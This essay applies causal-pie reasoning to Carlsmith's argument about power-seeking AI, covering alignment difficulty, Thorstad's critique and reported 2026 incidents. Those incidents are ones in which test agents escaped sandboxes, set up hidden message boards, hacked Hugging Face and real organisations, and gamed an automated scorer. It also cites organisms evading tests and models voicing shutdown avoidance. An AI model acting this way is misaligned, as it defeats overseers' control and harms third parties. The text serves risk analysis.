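The evidence on the other two properties also comes mostly from Anthropic. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company wants to move beyond conversation to systems that do complex, multi-step professional work independently, though it already sells products for complex tasks, such as Claude Code. Anthropic also told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether Claude beats the best engineers, which is what advanced capability requires. Premise 1 looks considerably more likely to be true than it did in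 2021, but none of this establishes that a single system has all three properties.

The evidence for incentives is easier to interpret. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. By the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

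Growth slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion, after rising by more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that relies on unnamed insiders. But premise 2 concerns the strength of the incentives rather than their growth, and $50 billion a year is a strong incentive. Disappointing sales can also add to the pressure to release something new.

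These totals don't separate agents from chatbots, so they only partly support a premise about APS systems. However, the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work as one reason for OpenAI's recovery over the summer. Anthropic also credits part of its growth to Claude Code and a similar product, Claude Cowork. Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly, so there would be an incentive to build agents even if they were just the cheapest way to supply what customers are paying for.

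There are also signs of the second path. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models. But according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes clear in its prospectus that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. Elsewhere in the prospectus, the company warns that this same practice of using AI to speed up its research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

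Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and it needs customers to pay for that. Such commitments would make it expensive to withdraw a successful product after a warning. Anthropic might still heed the warning, since a developer can withhold a model at its own expense.

### Causes that are certain to be present

If somebody demonstrated an APS system tomorrow, premise 1 would have probability 1, and multiplying by it would no longer change the estimate. The existence of such systems would still be a cause.

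Every house on a street contains oxygen, so an insurer leaves it out when estimating the chance of a fire. A survey of burned and unburned houses would find no association between oxygen and fire, because both groups had it. Yet oxygen is a cause of the fires, since sparks would not set a curtain alight in a kitchen filled with nitrogen. Rothman and Greenland's farmer, who fed yellow corn to every bird, similarly overlooked diet as a cause because it did not vary.

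Whether a component is a cause depends on what would happen without it, not on how likely it is to be present, so P(C) = 1 does not determine P(outcome | do(not C)). The existence of APS systems would remain a component of this catastrophe even if everyone took it for granted, because none of the routes in Carlsmith's argument could be completed without them.

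## Alignment difficulty and misaligned objectives

APS systems could exist in large numbers without harming anyone if they all did what their designers wanted. The catastrophe Carlsmith describes also requires at least one system with the wrong objectives, but he does not make the existence of such a system a separate premise. Premise 3 comes closest, stating that it will be much harder to build APS systems that stay free of misaligned power-seeking than to build ones that only look good enough to deploy.

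### Difficulty and what comes of it

Somebody could deploy a misaligned system even if alignment were easy. Washing one's hands before surgery is easy, but a surgeon who doesn't bother can still infect a patient. With many developers, even a low failure rate matters. Suppose alignment is so easy that each developer has only a 2% chance of getting it wrong, and 50 developers try independently. The chance that at least one of them fails is

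1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Carlsmith points out that the safety of different systems may be correlated. If all 50 developers used the same method and succeeded or failed together, the figure would drop to 2%. Either way, a system could be misaligned even if alignment isn't difficult.

The difficulty of alignment is not enough to cause a catastrophe either. Developers might find alignment so hard that they give up and keep their systems in the laboratory. Or a few careful developers might succeed at great expense while a reckless competitor fails, and people could then use the aligned systems to contain the misaligned one.

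Premise 3 can belong in the pie even though it doesn't report an event, because a component cause can be a standing condition, like the missing handrail. Alignment difficulty is distinct from the catastrophe, and it passes the removal test for any route in which a developer tries to build a safe system and fails. It also passes the intervention test, and because the premise is a comparison, there are two ways to intervene. Somebody could publish an easy and reliable method of alignment, or invent a test that exposes misaligned systems and so makes them less attractive to deploy. Either would reduce the number of misaligned systems that people deploy.

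The difficulty premise fails the screening-off test, for much the same reason as incentives do. Suppose a developer notices that its system is misaligned and wants to replace it. If alignment is easy and the developer was just careless, a safe replacement is ready within a month. If alignment is hard, the same system will probably be replaced by one with the same fault, and people who want aligned AI systems for their own defense may have to settle for less capable ones. Difficulty therefore affects correction as well as the supply of misaligned systems, so like incentives it belongs on the causal graph as a common cause rather than in the pie as a component.

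Participants in a workshop on MTAIR, a project that turned Carlsmith's argument into a probabilistic computer model, encountered this gap between the difficulty of alignment and actual misalignment. They took "alignment is hard" to mean hard enough that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, with a reasonable chance that any particular deployed system is too. They thought this was the best way to make the argument deductively valid. The argument is valid without this reading, since premises 5 and 6 are enough. But the reading replaces a comparison between engineering tasks with the existence of a misaligned system, which a list of causes must include.

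Several participants wanted to split the premise into the likelihood that people build misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. In causal terms, building misaligned systems is a component cause, and the difficulty of building aligned ones is a cause upstream of it. The participants also found premise 4 hard to estimate, partly because they doubted that its trillion-dollar threshold suits every takeover scenario, and partly because premise 3 leaves open whether aligned systems exist to help with defence.

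The same gap affects how to read the 40% that Carlsmith gave premise 3. The 40% is his probability for the comparison, given the first two premises. The probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system could be higher if developers are careless, or lower if they are cautious. The premise also concerns only what he calls *practical* alignment, which covers the situations a system actually meets. He expected *full* alignment, which covers every physically possible situation, to be very difficult. He was much less sure that practical alignment would be, since developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it. He thought that training systems strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment.

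### How objectives go wrong

Developers can end up with a misaligned system by rewarding the wrong thing. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. Hadshar describes a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with rewards for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score the most points by driving its boat in a circle, where it repeatedly crashed and caught fire, and it never finished the race.

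The consequences can be more serious outside games. A screening system that hospitals were using in 2019 predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than White patients who had fewer chronic illnesses.

A system can also learn the wrong objective from the right reward if some other goal coincided with success during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to treat collecting keys as a goal. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want sex and social status and often use birth control.

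Hadshar judged in 2023 that the evidence for specification gaming was strong, while examples of goal misgeneralization were few and open to interpretation. None of the cases she found was catastrophic. For a catastrophe, a system would have to appear to work as intended for long enough to reach an important position, then depart drastically from its designers' intentions. She also reported signs that the problem could grow with capability. In a 2022 study, Pan and colleagues gave agents misspecified goals and found that the more capable agents strayed further from the intended ones, sometimes very suddenly. In initial experiments the same year, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to express a desire to have power and avoid shutdown. Pan's result bears directly on the misaligned system as a component, while Perez's is weaker evidence because a model can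 express a desire for power without having that objective.

Other experiments concern whether a misaligned system would look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass. The organisms had no plan to deceive anybody, so a test can select for systems that merely pass it even without the deliberate deception people worry about in APS systems.

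A hide-and-seek experiment by OpenAI is relevant to power-seeking itself. The company trained two teams of AI agents in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with the blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. The agents learned to control objects because the objects were useful, even though nobody had rewarded them for it. However, as Carlsmith acknowledges, the trainers weren't trying to prevent this. The experiment therefore supports the claim that resources are useful for many goals, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to train a system not to seize them.

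The self-preserving behaviour that Anthropic warned investors about would be more directly relevant to this component if it came from one of the system's own objectives.

### What power-seeking requires

A misaligned system doesn't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that supplies electricity to two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could seriously harm people in the other town, but the system doesn't try to take over more computers or stop engineers from disconnecting it.

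In a 2025 essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith set out the conditions under which an AI system would go "rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways. He divides them into conditions on the system's agency, its motivation and its incentives. An earlier essay of his, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, covers the same ground for the extreme case of an attempt to take over the world. The conditions on agency and motivation are roughly these:

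| Group | The system must | How it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | be able to make and carry out plans | It only sorts email into folders. |
| Agency | be acting on a plan in this case | It could plan, but is only continuing a text. |
| Agency | stick to the plan | It drops the plan, like someone who gives up on going to the gym. |
| Agency | consider plans that involve gaining power | It goes to fetch coffee and never thinks of taking over the world. |
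| Motivation | care about some outcome in the world | It cares only about following a rule. |
| Motivation | care over a long enough period | It has ten minutes to finish a coding task. |

Incentives concern whether going rogue is the system's best choice. Carlsmith compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, much as an employee might weigh hacking into the company's payment system against simply doing her job. As a rough inequality, going rogue is rational for the system if

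p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × aversion > satisfaction

The system's estimate of its chance of success is p. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain, and *inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. *Aversion* is how bad a failed attempt would be, and *satisfaction* is how good the alternative to trying is.

Suppose the employee assigns a value of 10 to her job, 100 to the money, -30 to her guilt, and -50 to being caught. Stealing is rational for her only if her chance of success is above 50%. If she felt no guilt, the threshold would be 40%.

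The conditions on agency and motivation resemble component causes, because the system won't seek power by this route if any one of them is missing. But some of them repeat the definition of an APS system, so they shouldn't get a second slice in a pie that already includes such a system. The conditions also have little to do with misalignment, since a well-behaved system that helps a company grow over five years would meet all of them.

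The component in the pie is the fact that the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. The five quantities in the inequality are causes of this fact rather than separate components. None of them has a fixed level at which power-seeking starts, since the employee will accept worse odds if she feels less guilt.

Some of these upstream causes are outside the system. Good security lowers the system's chance of gaining power, and people can make not seeking power more attractive by offering the system more of what it values. Carlsmith calls this *option control*, and he calls shaping what the system wants *motivation control*. Societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. The slice for misalignment should therefore include the system's circumstances as well as its objectives. It could read "an APS system whose objectives, in the circumstances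 it meets, favour misaligned power-seeking", which is close to what Carlsmith meant in 2021 by a lack of practical alignment.

### Thorstad's argument

Why expect any system to fit that description? The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different agents will pursue power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking argument needs a much stronger version of this idea than its defenders have established. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation and separates claims that people often run together. Applied to power, they are:

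1. *Goal realization*: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal realization does not imply goal pursuit, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad says money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Goal pursuit doesn't imply catastrophic goal pursuit either. Most people want a salary, but very few want permanent control over humanity, and for most people the reason isn't just that they expect to fail.

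A misaligned system may lack Thorstad's scruples, but slight misalignment isn't enough to fill the gap. A system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad thinks the argument needs something like a system that cares far too little about the disempowerment of humans, or one that values some other goal so highly that achieving a feasible amount of it would outweigh disempowering everybody. He accepts that rewards can be wrong and that goals can misgeneralize, but he finds no example that comes close to this degree of misalignment, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

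Thorstad also suspects that more capable systems would be less prone to such mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the same aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving people tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

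This informal test is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith had already argued that an advanced system would probably understand what people want, since that is part of being capable. The difficulty is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake. If researchers trained agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, the agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever doing so earned them bananas. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can recognise the right answer, but a well-informed system with bad motives could do that too.

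### Counting possible objectives

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a class of simplified decision problems, keeping more options open tends to be optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 18.

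Thorstad objects that a designer could reverse this result by replacing shutdown with six harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. The harmless states would then outnumber the others six to three, so one of them would have the highest value in two thirds of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and we could make AI systems safe by telling them that they can count sheep. If we think a clever agent would instead treat counting sheep much like shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

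His other main objection is that the possible objectives are not equally likely to arise. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the number of other crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him any more likely to want to commit one. Similarly, even imperfect training makes some objectives much more likely than others.

This seems right, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar concession. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. How reliably training selects for good objectives is an empirical question that counting possibilities can't settle. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity, so the theorem wouldn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit even if it did predict behaviour.

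### Replies

If taking over the world is very easy for a system, a weak form of instrumental convergence may be enough. Carlsmith considers a superintelligent system that would be almost certain to succeed and could choose from a very wide variety of methods. In the inequality, p is then close to 1, so the system has little reason to fear failure. Inhibition also shrinks, since the system can probably find a method that avoids whatever it objects to doing. What remains is roughly

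ambition > satisfaction

The system then only has to expect *some* advantage from having taken over, compared with its best alternative. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system tasked only with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This would be absurd if taking over had any downside for the system, but here it has almost none.

People behave somewhat like this too. Carlsmith observes that most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

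The reply handles some of Thorstad's scruples better than others. A rule against lying or killing restricts only methods, and a system with enough methods may find one the rule doesn't cover. Concern for people's welfare and freedom counts against the result, whatever the method. A system that strongly disvalues human disempowerment would have no ambition to take over, however easy it was. The reply therefore weakens the demand for extreme misalignment but doesn't remove it.

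The argument also relies on an extreme level of capability. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the system may have other motivations that favour not taking over, much as someone may prefer a week with their family to a month-long campaign for world domination. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a single system could gain such power if capabilities rise very quickly, but he doesn't think it is obvious. He agrees that if taking over is hard or risky, the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seize power" needs a much more detailed argument.

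Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar view from decision theory. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has at least some truth, but may have limited use for prediction, because telling which of an agent's options gives it more power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His paper predates Thorstad's, so it doesn't answer it directly, but it supports the idea that instrumental convergence matters most when a takeover is feasible.

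Another reply follows from the wording of the premises. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, but premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, and premise 5 concerns their combined effects. One system with unusually bad objectives could complete the causal pie even if nearly all the others were harmless. Or many systems could each take a modest amount of power and together disempower humanity without any of them aiming to. A cause doesn't have to be typical of its kind, just as a short circuit can be a component cause of a house fire even though most short circuits don't burn down houses.

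This answers Thorstad's argument if the argument is about what the catastrophe requires, but much less so if it is about how likely the catastrophe is. If dangerous objectives are rare, someone who accepts the power-seeking argument has to explain why developers would produce one anyway and fail to notice it. The number of systems and the limits of testing could explain this, but we can't conclude from them that a severely misaligned system is likely without some estimate of how often training goes badly wrong.

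### One tendency under two premises

Thorstad notes that people defend both premise 3 and premise 4 by appealing to instrumental convergence. They support premise 4 by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and premise 3 by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Both premises therefore depend partly on how strongly the objectives of APS systems tend to favour power-seeking.

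The wording of premise 3 makes the overlap even closer, because the premise is already about misaligned power-seeking. The misaligned system it describes would seek power if someone deployed it. Premise 4 adds that someone does deploy the system or it escapes, and that the damage is large. A causal pie with one slice for a system that would seek power and another for its tendency to seek power would contain the same component twice.

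Double counting can also distort an estimate. Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40% and premise 4 a probability of 65%, which multiply to 26%. Suppose a reader finds Thorstad convincing and halves the first number to 20%. If her only doubt is whether systems would seek power at all, she should keep premise 4 at 65% and arrive at 13%. Premise 4 is conditional on premise 3, so it concerns futures in which systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and in those futures her doubt has largely turned out to be mistaken. Halving premise 4 as well, because Thorstad's argument is about power-seeking, would count the same doubt twice and give 6.5%. This mistake is easier to make with Thorstad's unconditional version of the premises.

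A smaller second reduction could still be reasonable, because premise 3 covers misaligned power-seeking of any size, while premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who accepts that many systems would seek a little power, but doubts that they would seek much, has a separate reason to lower the probability of premise 4.

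## Deployment and high-impact failure

Premise 4 combines four events: a misaligned APS system gets into a position to affect the world, it meets a situation in which its objectives favour seeking power, it seeks power in that situation, and such systems together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The first event is necessary because a system sealed in a laboratory can't disempower anyone.

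Events similar to the first three happened on a small scale in 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

### Release and access

Carlsmith counts an AI system as deployed when it has real-world influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions. This definition is broader than the common one, which is releasing a system to users. A system on a computer with no network connection counts as deployed if engineers build the power station it designs. Deployment can also happen in stages. OpenAI let a few people use its language model GPT-3 before opening it to others through an interface that the company still controlled.

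Most of his chapter on deployment nevertheless concerns release. He compares deployment to launching a product and asks why anyone would choose to launch a misaligned system. He uses a separate term, "unintentional deployment", for a system that breaks out of its test environment, and he thinks the main danger lies in systems that people deploy on purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only internally was mainly responsible. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained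 full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A properly sealed test environment would have prevented this attack, but a promise never to release the research model would not have, because OpenAI wasn't going to release it. The component cause is therefore access to the outside world, and release is one cause of that access.

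Release also exposes a system to far more situations than testers could invent, and it creates customers who will object to switching the system off. The first effect works through the inputs the system meets and the second through correction, so a causal pie that includes both doesn't need a separate component for release.

Carlsmith expected failures before deployment to be less harmful, other things equal, because developers generally have more control over a system while they are testing it. However, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company had tested the models without some of the protections that customers' versions have, to measure what the underlying models could do. It says the safeguards on its public models would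 have blocked the break-ins. A system with access can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release, so reading "deployed" as "released" leaves part of the risk out of premise 4.

### Triggering inputs

Access leads to this kind of harm only when the system meets a bad input, Carlsmith's term for a situation in which it seeks power in misaligned ways. Developers hope to find bad inputs before deployment, and they design some tests to provoke any tendency to seek power. But a system that behaves well throughout testing can still seek power later, because deployment brings opportunities that the tests didn't include. The system may also gain new abilities. A person who learns to hack into bank accounts, for example, becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so.

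Carlsmith illustrates this with a species of genetically engineered chimpanzee that is much cleverer than people. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps don't care about being helpful, and they would seize power if it got them more food, but they have no chance to in the laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, and everybody knows that the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. They can also win elections and wars for the people who consult them, so those who refuse lose. As people rely on the chimps for more and more, the chimps get opportunities to seize power that they never had in the laboratory, even though their motives haven't changed.

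In the OpenAI incident, the usual trigger for cheating was an impossible task. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

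Other agents were also a trigger. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in total. Because one system's misbehaviour can trigger another's, many systems are more likely to go wrong at once than if each failed independently.

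CyberScoop, a news site about computer security, quotes OpenAI as finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This supports Carlsmith's view that practical alignment depends heavily on circumstances. However, a product that people use constantly could still cause many break-ins at the lower rate. If, to use invented numbers, a model had a 1% chance of breaking into something on each test run, a hundredfold reduction would bring this down to 0.01%, and a million runs a day would still produce about 100 break-ins a day.

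Exposure to a bad input passes all four tests, much as a spark does when it has a curtain to land on. But it needs its own slice only if the slice for the misaligned system leaves it out. The wording suggested earlier for that slice already covers the circumstances the system encounters, so a separate slice would count the exposure twice.

### Whether the agents sought power

AI systems can seek power without gaining it, so the attempt is distinct from humanity's disempowerment and can be a cause of it. When AI systems succeed in taking control from people, their gain is the same event as the people's loss, so it is not a cause of that loss.

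Power-seeking is a component cause with its own causal pie, like the short circuit in the house fire. Its components are a system with the wrong objectives, access to the world, and a bad input.

Power-seeking counts as *misaligned* only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly doing something unintended, and they often wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

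They concluded that the main motive was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it. They had AI agents sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, of which these were among the most common:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
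| shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators had no time to check them carefully, and the model they used for the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself produced about 5% of the activity in the incident.

The attack was also unnecessary. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so the agents could have submitted the answers.

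Infrastructure and credentials are forms of power, at least for a hacker, and about two thirds of these agents showed a broad interest in them. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises in the permitted way, but they pursued a passing score by any means that seemed to work. The incident therefore fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking. It is also a good example of instrumental convergence, since an objective as ordinary as passing a test led hundreds of agents to break into a company.

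But it gives little support to what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. Passing a test doesn't require permanent control over humanity. Many agents even tried experiments that could end their runs, sacrificing their own chance of passing to get information for the others. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive humans rather than automated checks. The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

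The cases at Anthropic are harder to count as power-seeking. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The tests had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is part of an exercise is like the trading program that misjudges a share price, in that its unintended behaviour comes from a false belief. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

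Some details fit this account less well. In four of the runs, the older model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. In two of those it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but in the other two it had no such justification. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and in the process it tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

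None of these incidents makes premise 4 true. Nobody has established that the agents were APS systems, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

### The trillion-dollar threshold

Carlsmith gives a trillion dollars of damage only as an example of high impact, and no causal step in the argument depends on the figure being one trillion rather than half a trillion or two. Similarly, an insurer's report on the house fire might record when the damage passed $50,000. The fire had to pass that point before it destroyed the house, but passing it didn't make the fire spread.

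Whether every takeover has to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage depends on what counts as damage. If humanity's loss of control counts, a takeover passes this threshold just by succeeding, and the damage is part of the outcome. If only ordinary losses count, such as stolen money and wrecked power stations, a takeover could happen without them, so the threshold fails the removal test.

An AI system could run one company's supply chain so well that other companies, and then government ministries, hand over theirs. The system might break no laws, and the economy might grow. But when people wanted to make these decisions themselves again, they would be unable to, because the system had arranged matters to keep its position. Carlsmith allows for something like this when he says a misaligned system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as providing valuable goods and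 services.

Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought of similar cases, including a system that gains its resources by entirely legitimate means and a silent coup that works through manipulation and economic pressure. They found that a trillion dollars of damage did not fit naturally as an intermediate stage in some of their scenarios. If a takeover skips that stage, premise 4 is false and the product of the six probabilities does not include the takeover, which is another reason to treat the product as a lower bound.

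The participants also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. If it does, the premise could come true because people responded well. For example, $100 billion of damage followed by $950 billion of spending on computer security would pass the threshold. The same damage with no spending on security would not, even though the world would probably be in more danger.

The total also combines the damage from separate incidents, so a thousand unconnected incidents costing slightly more than $1 billion each would be enough, though they might alarm people much less than one disaster of the same size.

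Damage can still help to cause disempowerment. If misaligned systems destroy the communications that people would use to organise a response, the response will be weaker. The component cause is then the loss of communications, regardless of the repair cost. Burning down holiday resorts that cost as much to repair would leave humanity much better able to fight back.

### Warning shots

A very large failure would be evidence that safeguards are weak, so learning of one should raise our estimate of the chance of disempowerment. But the failure might also frighten people into correcting the problem and so prevent something worse. This difference between what a failure indicates and what it causes matters for interpreting premise 5's probability.

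Carlsmith uses the term *warning shots* for misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems. Such systems are easier to stop. A laboratory can shut down a system it sees trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but getting rid of one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is much harder. Weaker systems are also more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. Carlsmith would therefore prefer warning shots to come early, which would also give researchers more time to work out what they mean.

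Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a problem of this sort well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't continue with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. People have shown such restraint before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and people have mostly avoided human cloning. Carlsmith thinks frightening AI failures could similarly lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans on some kinds of system, and that these measures could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

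He doesn't want to rely on them, though, partly because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. Suppose a developer catches a system lying and penalises lies in training. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies the developer would detect. Either way, it behaves the same in the next test.

The warnings could also stop even though the problem remains. A more capable system is better at working out what people want to see and which attempts to gain power would fail. Its developers may then see fewer incidents and conclude that they have fixed the problem, or that earlier systems misbehaved only because they were not clever enough. There may not even be a period of clumsy attempts. Understanding the benefits of power is closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught, so a system may learn both at nearly the same time. It could then behave well until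 long after deployment, when other systems have caused enough disruption to make an attempt worthwhile.

And as the climate comparison suggested, people may understand a warning perfectly well and carry on because stopping would cost them too much.

### Responses in 2026

OpenAI had its first warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, who drew partly on OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software that OpenAI provided for them. Their heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, worked on the weakness the agents had used, and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages.

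OpenAI allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. By the following evening the agents had a new message board, and by 13 July they had administrator access again. OpenAI had dealt with the means the agents used but not their tendency to use such means. This is very close to the superficial repair that worried Carlsmith. According to Axios, OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

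The attack itself had much larger consequences. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary and so a weak source, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training. Meta also disclosed that at least one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. In late August OpenAI was still pausing some model work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

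The incidents did only a minute fraction of the damage premise 4 requires, yet they led competing companies to examine their own systems and accept delays, which is a better response than a pessimist might have predicted. So correction can begin long before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. If that early correction works, premise 4 never comes true, so how well correction works affects the likelihood of premise 4 as well as premise 5.

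The pauses are weaker evidence that anybody has solved the underlying problem. A pause gives researchers time, but its value depends on whether they use that time to find out why the agents misbehaved. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the causes. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

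People were also slow to notice some of the incidents. Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened, and only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

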